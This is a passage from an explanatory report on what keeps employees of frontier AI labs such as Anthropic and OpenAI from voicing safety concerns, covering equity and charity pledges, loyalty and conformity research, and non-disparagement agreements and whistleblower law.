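Options can also discourage people from speaking more than shares do. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at $80 when they trade at $100. If the price falls by 30 per cent, to $70, a shareholder still has 70 per cent of the original value, but exercising the option would gain the employee nothing. An early Anthropic employee with an option to buy at a few dollars is in nearly the same position as a shareholder, so a finding about options may overstate the pressure on her.

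Accounting fraud is also illegal and fairly easy to recognize. An employee who reports invented sales can expect regulators to act and the share price to collapse. A researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast may have nothing illegal to report, and investors may not react. She has less reason to fear for the value of her shares, but also less reason to think that losing her job would achieve anything.

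### Investment in the job and the prospect of another

An older finding seems to point the other way. In *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1988), Caryl Rusbult, Dan Farrell, Glen Rogers and Arch Mainous studied what dissatisfied workers do. To Hirschman's three responses they added neglect, in which a worker stays but lets her work slide. By loyalty they meant waiting patiently for things to improve, which is close to what writers on this subject usually call silence. Their three studies used different methods, including asking people to imagine themselves in an unsatisfying job and analysing surveys of real workers.

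Workers who had invested more in their jobs, through years of service or benefits they would lose by leaving, were more inclined to use voice or wait patiently, and less inclined to exit or neglect their work. Good job alternatives encouraged exit and voice and discouraged waiting, but had no clear effect on neglect.

Unvested equity is an investment that ties someone to a job, so on these findings it should make a researcher speak up more, while the study of misreporting companies suggests that it keeps people quiet. The two are compatible if the effect of equity depends on who hears the complaint and what it would do to the company. Rusbult and colleagues counted whistleblowing as voice, but they also counted talking to a supervisor and suggesting solutions, which are far more common. An employee with $4 million in equity has good reason to report a flaw that might embarrass her company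 next year if managers can quietly fix it now. She has much less reason to tell a newspaper about it, or to suggest that the company give up its main product.

Equity could therefore encourage debate inside a lab without making its staff any more willing to criticize it publicly. It might also affect what they argue about in meetings, because a safety improvement that protects the share price would have many more wealthy supporters than one that would ruin the business. Carlsmith expected the same pattern in what staff could achieve from inside, for reasons unrelated to his own pay.

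The finding about alternatives fits lab staff less well. An AI researcher who loses her job may have several offers within a week, so voice should carry little risk for her. Yet Ngo was afraid of being dismissed from OpenAI even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving.

A new employer would pay the researcher in the example at today's rates but doesn't owe her the gains on her old shares. Asianet Newsable says that Anthropic's valuation was less than $20 billion two years before it reached $965 billion in May 2026. Exame puts it at $1.4 trillion at the start of December, at least 70 times its 2024 value. Issuing new shares will have diluted the gain on each old one, but a grant that looked like a pleasant bonus to a recruit in 2024 may now be worth a fortune, and part of it may still be unvested. If a rival offered the researcher $1 million in new equity to make up for the $2.4 million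 she had lost, she would still be $1.4 million poorer. The expected cost of speaking would fall from $120,000 to $70,000.

The same gain also weakens her bargaining position in private. In Clark and colleagues' model, she has leverage only if managers believe she would rather leave than stay and keep quiet. A manager who knows she would forfeit $2.4 million by resigning has some reason to doubt that, however many job offers she has. If she is senior, the company may need her so much that the doubt doesn't matter.

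The other jobs open to a safety-minded researcher may be at companies she trusts even less, or at non-profits that can't pay nearly as much. A job building models at another lab may be easy to get, but it isn't a good alternative if she objects to that work.

Some of what she fears losing isn't money. Even so, the puzzle is a reason not to put too much weight on equity. If equity were the main reason people stay quiet, staff who have little of it unvested and could easily change jobs should be noticeably outspoken, and nobody seems to have checked whether they are. A survey such as AIWI's could ask roughly how much unvested equity respondents hold, though nervous employees might not want to say.

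### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

When Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked in a comment why he felt comfortable taking equity. In his new job, he might one day conclude that further training or release was unsafe. The reader thought one of the most basic precautions for such a job was to make sure he wouldn't lose a huge sum by saying so. Ideally, staff who judge risk would also sell their shares in other AI companies, but they have far more influence over the value of their own employer's shares.

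A different Anthropic employee, who held equity, answered first. The employee doubted that it had much effect on their decisions and thought the good the money could do was worth the risk. When arguing inside the company for things that would cost it business, the employee didn't notice the shares influencing the decision and wasn't sure the shares had ever come to mind.

Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably worry about this, but thought other things were a much bigger source of bias, such as having a secure, high-status job, being among the people who know what is going on, and not wanting to hurt colleagues' feelings.

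The reply about unnoticed bias seems right to me, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is, and it applies equally to the employee's ranking of the other pressures. People who can't tell by introspection whether money affects them also can't tell whether it affects them less than friendship does. Another participant sensibly concluded that people should turn down the equity even if they believe colleagues' opinions distort their judgment more than shares do, and should make a separate plan for dealing with the colleagues.

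One reader asked what good wealth would be if humanity didn't survive, and thought that anyone whose judgment equity could sway was probably wrong for the job. The original critic was more forgiving, and doubted that it would ever be obvious on a given day that survival was at stake or that a particular objection would help. Honourable people rationalize when the evidence is ambiguous, which is why society prefers that powerful people not have extreme conflicts of interest.

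The discussion also included a good argument for keeping some shares. An employee who tells colleagues that a release should wait, even though everyone including her will lose money, may persuade them better than someone with nothing at stake. This probably works less well with outsiders, many of whom already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business and can't tell what would really help the company. The employee who had answered first saw some value in having at least one colleague whom nobody could suspect of protecting an investment. Before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky gave another reason why his wife, the company's president, wasn't planning to divest fully. Her shares carried voting rights, so giving them up could affect who governed the company. He added that being married to her would leave him with a conflict of interest either way.

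Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He pointed out that equity can do more than bias judgment, because a person may see clearly that a decision is best for the world and still not want to lose money over it. He thought the problem was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also gave weight to security, family, and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with friends and colleagues, and give it up later if his role or the situation changed.

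Refusing the money would have been easiest at the beginning. If his influence grows, he will have more reason to give up the shares, but by then they may be worth far more, and he will be used to having them. He said in advance which restrictions on his writing would make him leave, and he could also have said what kind of role would make him sell. Still, few people in his position have explained their reasoning so openly, and anyone who reads his opinion of Anthropic can take the equity into account.

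Carlsmith was unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Labs could pay all staff in cash, which would remove this conflict but not the fear of losing a good salary. They could instead pay only safety staff in cash, at the same total value, or deny safety staff equity without replacing it. In that last case, safety staff would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some good researchers would choose that work instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash seems best to me for people who evaluate danger, although the executives who decide what to do with their findings would still have the conflict.

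### Pledged shares

Many Anthropic employees have pledged part of their equity to charity, which makes the cost of speaking look different. Early employees could pledge up to half their equity, and the company would add three shares for each one given. Newer employees can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. About half the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, says the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to honour pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees might give about $23 billion and the company $53 billion, depending on the share price and whether people keep their promises.

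Suppose the researcher with $4 million joined early and pledged half. She keeps $2 million, and charities can expect $2 million from her and $6 million from Anthropic. If 60 per cent of each part depends on shares that haven't vested, dismissal would cost her $1.2 million and the charities $4.8 million. At a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected cost of speaking is $60,000 for her and $240,000 for the charities. The pledge halves her selfish reason for silence but adds an altruistic one four times as large as what remains. The same holds for the question of stopping, where a 30 per cent fall in value would cost her $600,000 and the charities $2.4 million.

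In the decision model, the charities' loss is part of the good she does by staying, so it doesn't belong in K, her personal loss. She can honestly say she is keeping quiet for the sake of other people. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its best programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so $240,000 would save about 48 people. Someone who would be ashamed to stay silent for a bigger house may feel no shame about staying silent to fund charities.

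But if she believes her company might help to kill everyone, 48 lives is a small number. Saving 48 people out of 8 billion is equivalent to cutting the chance of extinction by six in a billion. If she thinks her statement would cut it by more than that, the donation can't justify her silence. Nobody can estimate such a tiny probability, and she may agree with Nanda that speaking would do harm, but then her reason to keep quiet has nothing to do with the money. The donation could justify silence about a smaller matter, such as a clumsy product launch that endangered nobody.

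Employees could also be tempted to keep their shares for the charities' sake. An Anthropic employee who has helped colleagues plan their giving believed that many sellers in earlier company share sales had used the proceeds to exercise more options, because tax rules made that a powerful way to increase later donations. If so, some of the most generous staff came out of those sales with more of their wealth tied to Anthropic. Similarly, Anthropic structured its own Public Benefit Fund so that the fund's stake increases as the company grows, and UA.News gives the next threshold as about $124.50 a share.

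Some of the money may go to organizations that would otherwise criticize the labs. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of it would go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety research. A small non-profit that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic employees next year has a reason to be polite about the company now, even if no donor would ask for that.

A researcher who notices this pressure could give her vested shares to a charity early and let it sell them. The money would then be safe even if she were fired or the share price fell. For now, the listing rules limit how much she can give. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

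## Whether attachment to the team suppresses dissent or produces it

Even a researcher with no shares in her company has something to lose by objecting if she likes her colleagues and is proud of what they have built. But people who care about a group also have more reason to object when they think it is going wrong. Attachment could therefore make lab staff quieter or more outspoken, and psychologists have found some evidence for each effect.

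Hirschman expected attachment to suppress dissent at first and produce it later. He drew on research suggesting that people value a group more if they suffered to get into it. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women students who had to read obscene words aloud before joining a discussion group rated its deliberately dull discussion higher than did women who had faced a milder test or none. Hirschman reasoned that members who had sacrificed a lot to join an organization would be slow to admit that it was getting worse, because that would mean their sacrifice had been wasted. A heavy penalty for leaving would also encourage them to deceive themselves. Once they could no longer deny the decline, though, he expected them to fight harder than other members to reverse it. He helped design an experiment to test this and included the plan in an appendix to his book.

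Frontier labs are hard to get into. A recruit may have studied for years, passed many interviews, and defended her decision to friends who thought she shouldn't go. Suppose her lab's standards slip steadily, and an ordinary member would complain after three months, while she would admit the problem only after eight and then complain twice as forcefully. If the lab makes an irreversible mistake in the sixth month, her complaint will come too late to prevent it, however forceful it is.

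### Loyalty as a reason not to report

Research on whistleblowing gives more support to the idea that loyalty keeps people quiet. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argued that reporting someone's wrongdoing pits fairness, which demands equal treatment for everyone, against loyalty, which favours one's own group. They ran five studies with people recruited online.

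In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to murder. Those who put fairness further above loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). The researchers then tried to shift the priorities of 142 other people by having them write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the justice essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. A repeat with 151 people gave 4.67 and 4.30. In the 142-person experiment, the essays made a clear difference when the culprit was a family member (4.44 against 3.56) but hardly any when the culprit was a stranger.

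Another 135 people recalled a time when they had reported someone they knew, or had chosen not to. Those who had reported rated how much fairness influenced their decision at 8.0 out of 10, and loyalty at 4.7. Those who hadn't rated fairness at 4.5 and loyalty at 7.6, though people may rationalize their choices in hindsight. Finally, 157 online workers wrote about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw shoddy work that a previous worker had supposedly done. The fairness group was more willing to report that worker (4.36 versus 3.72 on a seven-point scale).

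These studies mostly made people choose between the two values, so they don't show that attachment alone silences anyone. In the first study, neither value predicted reporting on its own. Turning in a thief is also different from telling a newspaper that one's company is moving too fast. The closest parallel at a lab is a disclosure that would hurt a friend. If a researcher reveals that the testers had only six days, the colleague who approved the tests may get the blame.

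Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey answered by 42,020 American federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. The researchers counted 1,764 of them as whistleblowers and 1,312 as having told nobody, and excluded 601 who had told only friends, family, co-workers or someone unspecified. Concern for the fair treatment of people outside the organization was associated with reporting, while loyalty to the organization was associated with not reporting.

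In this study, telling one's own supervisor counted as whistleblowing, so the finding isn't only about going to the press. But the loyalty questions were about concerns over being disloyal, and an employee who sees reporting as a betrayal is naturally less likely to report. Another employee, just as fond of the agency, might think that covering up the waste would be the betrayal. The survey also took place after the events, so some people may have stopped feeling loyal because of how their agency treated them when they reported.

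A second study polled 150 people from various professions and gave similar results. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that participants overestimated the role of organizational factors in decisions to report, such as whether employers teach staff how to report wrongdoing, and underestimated the role of loyalty and concern for others. Organizational factors did help predict whether whistleblowers reported inside or outside the organization. A good reporting channel at a lab may therefore affect where staff take their concerns more than whether they raise them.

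### Dissent for the group's sake

The psychologist Dominic Packer made a different prediction in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). He distinguished dissent, which means challenging a group's norms to change them, from disengagement, which means keeping one's distance from the group. Strongly attached members usually conform, but under his normative conflict model they are likely to challenge a norm that conflicts with another standard they care about, especially if they think the norm is harming the group. Members who care less about the group may see the same harm and not bother to object. According to the title of a later Packer paper in a Group Processes Lab publication list, weakly identified members remain silent, unlike strongly identified ones.

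Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the model in four studies. In one, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and those strongly attached to the group said they had spoken up for its benefit. In two experiments, strongly attached members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals.

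How people think about the decision also seems to matter. In two experiments described in *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, strongly attached members were more willing to dissent than weakly attached ones when they were thinking abstractly, which favours long-term goals over keeping the peace now. A researcher busy preparing for a launch might be less ready to object than she would be in a quiet week, if someone asked her what the company should look like in five years.

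Some workplace studies do not support Packer. In some, employees who identified strongly with their organization were no more likely than others to break its rules for its own good, and in others they were less likely.

Packer's findings and the whistleblowing studies can both be right, because they concern different acts. Attachment may make people more willing to argue with the group about what is good for it, but less willing to expose its members to punishment. At a lab, whether attachment leads a researcher to object would depend partly on whom she expects a decision to hurt. If she thinks a rushed test will embarrass the company in a month, her attachment gives her a reason to say so. Her attachment gives her much less reason to object if she thinks a release will please customers, enrich everyone she works with and make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Her colleagues would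 die in the catastrophe too, but the benefits to the company are certain and will come soon.

### How a group hears criticism

Whether an employee objects also depends on how she expects her colleagues to take it. Matthew Hornsey and other psychologists have studied the intergroup sensitivity effect. In a typical experiment, Australians read unflattering remarks about Australians. The experimenters tell some of them that the speaker is Australian and others that the speaker is foreign. Readers take the same remarks worse when they think the speaker is foreign.

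Hornsey and Imani found in 2004 that people preferred criticism of their group from insiders, however much experience an outsider had of it, because they thought insiders meant to be constructive. Related experiments suggested that insiders lose this advantage if they don't seem to care about the group, and lose some of it if they criticize the group in front of outsiders.

If this holds at labs, a researcher will persuade more colleagues with an internal memo than with the same text in a newspaper. That supports Nanda's advice, at least for changing minds within the company. A researcher who resigns should also find that former colleagues take her criticism worse than they did the week before, although she knows just as much.

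But the effect describes how the criticized group reacts, and a legislator doesn't belong to the lab. He has no reason to wish the researcher had kept her complaint in-house, so a public statement could be worth making even if it irritated nearly everyone she works with.

People may receive an insider's criticism better than an outsider's, but being an insider doesn't fully protect the critic, even in private. The challengers whom people rated lower in Burris's experiments were insiders too.

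Hornsey's findings suggest that an employee who criticizes her company should show that she cares about it. Evan Hubinger did something like this when he backed Jacob Coxon's warning but defended Anthropic's intentions, as did Joshua Achiam when he criticized OpenAI's subpoenas. Showing loyalty probably makes the criticism easier for colleagues to accept, but it may also reassure legislators, which the critic may not want.

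Colleagues may also disagree with the critic about whether she is loyal. For *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) surveyed 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris, 340 who supported Donald Trump, and 294 Democrats six weeks before the 2024 presidential election, and tried to reach them again one week before and two weeks after it. Trump's supporters saw the dissenters as less loyal, less typical of Republicans and more likely to defect than the dissenters saw themselves. On a scale from −100 to 100, the baseline estimate of Trump supporters' warmth towards the dissenters was about −52, while the dissenters' warmth towards people like themselves was about 62.

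People in every group felt warmer towards the dissenters if they thought them loyal. It was less clear whether an appeal to a larger cause helped. Six weeks before the election, Trump supporters who thought the dissenters were putting country before party felt warmer towards them, but a week before it the relation had reversed. Over the whole period there was no clear relation. Voting for the other party's candidate is more like joining a rival lab than criticizing one's own, so a lab's internal critics can probably expect a milder reaction. But their colleagues may not recognize the loyalty they feel.

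### Losing face with colleagues

Samuel Buteau ran into this problem when he asked friends at labs to say publicly that they would prefer an international agreement to the race. In the appeal he wrote with Mateusz Bagiński, he reconstructed a conversation he says he has had many times in roughly this form. The friend accepts the logic of Buteau's claim that asking for a limit on every company is the more loyal position, but says "the vibes are all wrong." The friend explains that colleagues aren't reasonable about this and would react very badly, mentions the possibility of being fired, and then suggests discussing it again in a few months.

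Buteau says he feels betrayed, and complains that the friend will do much more to accommodate colleagues than to accommodate him. The friend is bound to disappoint somebody, and colleagues are there every day. If an employee sees her team 200 days a year and an old friend on ten, a slight coolness at work may hurt more than a serious quarrel outside it. Buteau promises that many outsiders would support the friend after a dismissal. That might be a great comfort in a crisis, but it doesn't make up for a year of awkwardness with colleagues.

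In the decision model, this loss of approval is part of K, the personal harm of speaking while employed. It also affects d, the share of her influence she would lose, because colleagues who no longer enjoy her company may stop asking for her opinion. New legal protections would do little about either effect, since a court order reinstating her after a dismissal wouldn't restore her team's approval.

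In the published version, Buteau calls the employer EvilCorp. If he talks like that to his friends, he may have made them more defensive, since Hornsey's research suggests that people react that way when an outsider insults their group. He also wrote both sides of the conversation himself, so it is weak evidence of what lab staff in general fear, and even weaker evidence of how their colleagues would react.

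The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium, by contrast, met little disapproval for saying so inside the company. Buteau's friend was considering a public statement, which the intergroup sensitivity effect predicts colleagues would mind more. The employee also builds models for Anthropic and thinks that work is probably good for the world, so colleagues have little reason to suspect a lack of commitment. And the employee was criticizing the whole world's approach to AI, which is easier for colleagues to accept than a complaint about one of the company's recent releases.

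The companies may differ, as the employee thought they did. The friend may also be wrong about colleagues who would privately agree. The friend could find out with fairly little risk by telling two or three of them first, then posting a comment on an internal channel if they take it well. If they take it badly, the friend will have lost less than by making a public statement.

### The company, the team or the mission

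An employee who says she is loyal to her lab may mean the company, the dozen people she works with, or the purpose that brought her there. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that a potential whistleblower has to choose between loyalties, as well as between loyalty and fairness. Reminding people of the larger groups they belong to, instead of the smaller ones, may make it easier for them to report wrongdoing.

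Loyalty to the company should make a safety-minded employee willing to report problems that could damage it, and reluctant to say anything in public that a rival could use. It can also produce open revolt. Many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned were presumably defending a company they were attached to, though they also had money at stake. A lab with devoted employees may therefore have plenty of dissent, but little of it in favour of caution.

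Loyalty to the team is probably the kind of loyalty most likely to keep a mistake hidden, since in the essay experiments people were least willing to report those closest to them. It can also keep an employee from resigning, because her friends would have to do her work. But a close team may be more willing to challenge executives than any of its members would be alone. If the company promises a safety team computing power and doesn't deliver it, ten people who trust one another can complain together without worrying that the others will back down.

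Loyalty to the mission looks like the best source of dissent at a lab that claims to exist for safety. Joe Carlsmith described Anthropic's stated mission as roughly to do what is best for the world regarding AI. He concluded that every employee's job there includes, in a sense, making sure their decisions don't increase the risk of catastrophe. An employee who tells her managers that a release is reckless can truthfully say she is doing what they hired her to do. Waytz and colleagues similarly suggested presenting whistleblowing as "larger loyalty", meaning allegiance to society as a whole.

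But commitment to a mission can also keep her quiet. Suppose she believes that the world's best hope is for the most careful lab to stay ahead. Anything that slows or embarrasses her company then seems to make everyone less safe, so loyalty to the mission requires the same silence as loyalty to the company. Coxon thought many people at Anthropic reasoned roughly like this. In Packer's model, such a person will conform, because she doesn't see racing as a norm that harms the group or betrays its values. She may argue passionately for another week of testing without ever asking whether her company should be racing.

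A safety-minded employee could check whether she is loyal to the mission or to the company by imagining that a rival lab has solved the main safety problem first and given the solution away. If she cares most about the mission, she should be delighted. If her first feeling is disappointment, she is at least partly attached to the company. That would be human, but she should be suspicious if she always concludes that the mission requires whatever helps the company.

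Campaigners who want a safety-minded employee to speak out might do better to appeal to the company's mission than to attack the company, since calling it evil invites her to defend it. They could instead ask whether the latest release served the purpose she joined for, which gives her a reason to object while still caring about the company.

### When everyone nearby believes the same thing

So far this report has assumed that the researcher knows what she thinks and must decide whether to say it. Her colleagues can also change what she thinks, so that she has no disagreement to withhold. During the argument over Carlsmith's equity, one participant repeated a claim from an earlier discussion and thought it might be true that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably distorts a person's judgment more than equity does.

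Nobody seems to have measured whether attachment to colleagues biases a researcher's judgment, but there is good reason to take the possibility seriously. A researcher knows which way her shares might bias her and can try to correct for it. Her colleagues' opinions are harder to correct for because they are also evidence. Her colleagues are intelligent, know the subject, and may have seen results that outsiders haven't.

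An employee who treats her colleagues' agreement as evidence can easily count it too many times. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her lab's safety plan is adequate, and that each colleague judges such questions correctly 60 per cent of the time. If one colleague tells her the plan is adequate, she should raise her estimate to 60 per cent. If ten colleagues reached that conclusion independently, she should raise it to about 98 per cent. But if all ten got it from the same persuasive memo, she has heard only one opinion, and her estimate should stay at about 60 per cent. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if people who thought the plan was hopeless turned down the job or have already left.

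The participant noted that a pessimist who spends every evening with people who expect extinction is also likely to count one argument ten times. But the participant thought it reasonable to ask more of people at AI companies, since they are building something that may destroy the world.

Carlsmith worried that gathering so many safety-minded people at Anthropic could make them think alike and become less willing to criticize the company. He joined anyway, after publishing many of his main views about AI, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. He would not promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues', because he had no strong reason to distrust what he might learn. That seems right, since a person who could learn nothing from working at a lab would have little reason to go there.

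If his views change, his friends could ask him what changed his mind. If it was an experiment or an argument, they can examine it unless it is confidential. If he can only say that the sensible people around him aren't very worried, they should ask how many of those people reached that view on their own.

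## What contracts, company rules and whistleblower law let staff say

A researcher who has kept her own opinion, and is willing to annoy her colleagues by voicing it, still has to consider what she has signed. The US Constitution protects her speech from punishment by the government, but not from dismissal by a private company. Whether she can criticize her employer and keep her job therefore depends on her contract, the company's rules and a few statutes that protect particular disclosures.

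### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign papers promising never to criticize it. A separation letter, in a passage that the blogger Hasnain copied from Vox, required anyone with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. The release contained a non-disparagement clause. Vox's reporter Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

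Employees normally keep vested equity even if they are dismissed. Under the agreements, an employee with $4 million in vested equity could lose all of it for one critical remark after she left. The agreements were secret, so current staff didn't know what they would have to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He believed this would cost him equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could say that he had lost trust in the company's leaders, and people began to ask why other former employees said so little. Vox published its report on the agreements on 17 May, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned.

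Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. A few days later Vox obtained company documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

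On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual." In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the departing employee. People who negotiated their departure are the most likely to have one, and they may include the senior staff outsiders would most like to hear from.

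Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from these clauses. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the following days, pointed out how few of them had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to a trick that some internet companies use. They state on their websites that they have never received a secret order to hand over customers' data, and delete the statement if they receive one. A former employee can similarly announce that she is free to criticize OpenAI. If she doesn't, she may still be bound, or she may just not have got round to it.

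### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some departing employees to sign similar promises and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recognized that routinely using such clauses, even in narrow cases, conflicted with its mission, and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against someone raising safety concerns.

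McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Habryka disputed this, saying the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, confirmed that his agreement explicitly barred him from discussing its existence. Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic put these clauses in severance agreements, so a leaver who refused to sign gave up the severance money. OpenAI's leavers risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned, and nobody has shown that Anthropic threatened anyone's. The effect on the public is much the same, though, because a former employee who signs says nothing and can't explain why. McCandlish's assurance also covered only safety concerns, so a leaver who wanted to criticize Anthropic's lobbying, for example, would have had to guess whether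 that counted.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for staff to be free to speak outside their companies. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously. Nanda, the best-known advocate of raising concerns internally, was the only person who signed by name while working at a lab.

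The signers argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report crimes and other breaches of law, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

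- A company would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
- It would let current and former staff raise concerns about risk with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risk after other processes had failed.

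The fourth request goes furthest. The signers wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until their company had a proper anonymous process. Once it did, they accepted that staff should try that process first.

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, was sympathetic but found the accusations thin. It noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality might explain the lack of detail. The signers might also have had nothing worse to report. Readers can't tell which explanation is right while the agreements stand, and that is a good argument for the letter even if one doubts the signers' fears.

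### What happens when the law limits secrecy agreements

Other industries offer some evidence of how much such contracts stop workers from saying. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied what workers wrote about their employers on Glassdoor, a website where staff review companies, after three American states stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect in California in January 2019, New Jersey in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020.

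The researchers compared the change in those states with the change elsewhere, and industries where the agreements are common with industries where they are rare. For example, if ratings in California fell after its law by 0.3 stars in industries where the agreements are common and by 0.1 where they are rare, while ratings in other states fell by 0.05 in both, the gap between the two kinds of industry would have widened by 0.2 stars in California and not at all elsewhere. The researchers would attribute that 0.2 to the law.

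In the final results, published in Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6 per cent, which would take a company from 3.5 stars to 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". In the 2022 version, reviewers also became 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid.

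Sockin and colleagues attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage, which peaked around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar but temporary effect more than a year earlier, before any of the laws existed. Some workers may therefore have spoken because the subject was in the news, without knowing that their rights had changed.

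Complaints seem to have reached newspapers and regulators as well. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements, press coverage of the affected companies increased and became more negative. Most of the increase was in coverage of companies with large workforces and high media visibility. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found that whistleblowers prompted more safety inspections. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that working conditions then improved.

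Employers may also respond by not hiring people who might complain. Chen, Ma and Zhang found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that when states weakened secrecy agreements in harassment cases, start-ups hired about 8 per cent fewer women, and the drop was concentrated among junior women. A lab might similarly hire fewer safety-minded people if it expected them to use new rights against it. This would be hard to prove, because the lab could say that another candidate was better.

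These studies are a reason to think contracts keep people quiet, but the effects on reviews were moderate, and most reviewers had far less money at stake than a lab researcher. Reviewers were also describing bad bosses, whom any worker can recognize. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their clauses in 2024, and their staff spoke much more freely in 2026, but so much else had changed by then that nobody can say how much the clauses had mattered.

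### What the labs allow now

By the time of the June 2024 letter, OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline and formed a safety committee. The Decoder noted that the committee included Altman, the chief executive. An employee with a complaint about him might have wondered who would read it. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its policy on handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously and not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises are useful, but a company can usually change its own rules more easily than a signed contract, and Anthropic has revised that policy several times.

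A reporting channel also doesn't help someone who wants to publish an opinion. According to Nanda, Google DeepMind controls who may give interviews. The leading labs' rules on personal posts are mostly loose, so employees have to guess what their managers will tolerate.

Joe Carlsmith avoided some of the guessing about what he could publish by agreeing on terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for writing specifically about his work there, such as the document that describes Claude's character. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep the communications staff informally updated on his writing. He also expected confidentiality, informal pressure and busyness to limit him in ways no agreement would prevent.

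On these terms, he can say that AI may destroy humanity, support a ban, or call Anthropic's latest release a mistake. He needs approval only for the subject he has the most inside knowledge about. That is reasonable for an essayist with opinions about the whole field, but it would be less useful to a tester, whose most important criticism is likely to be about her own tests.

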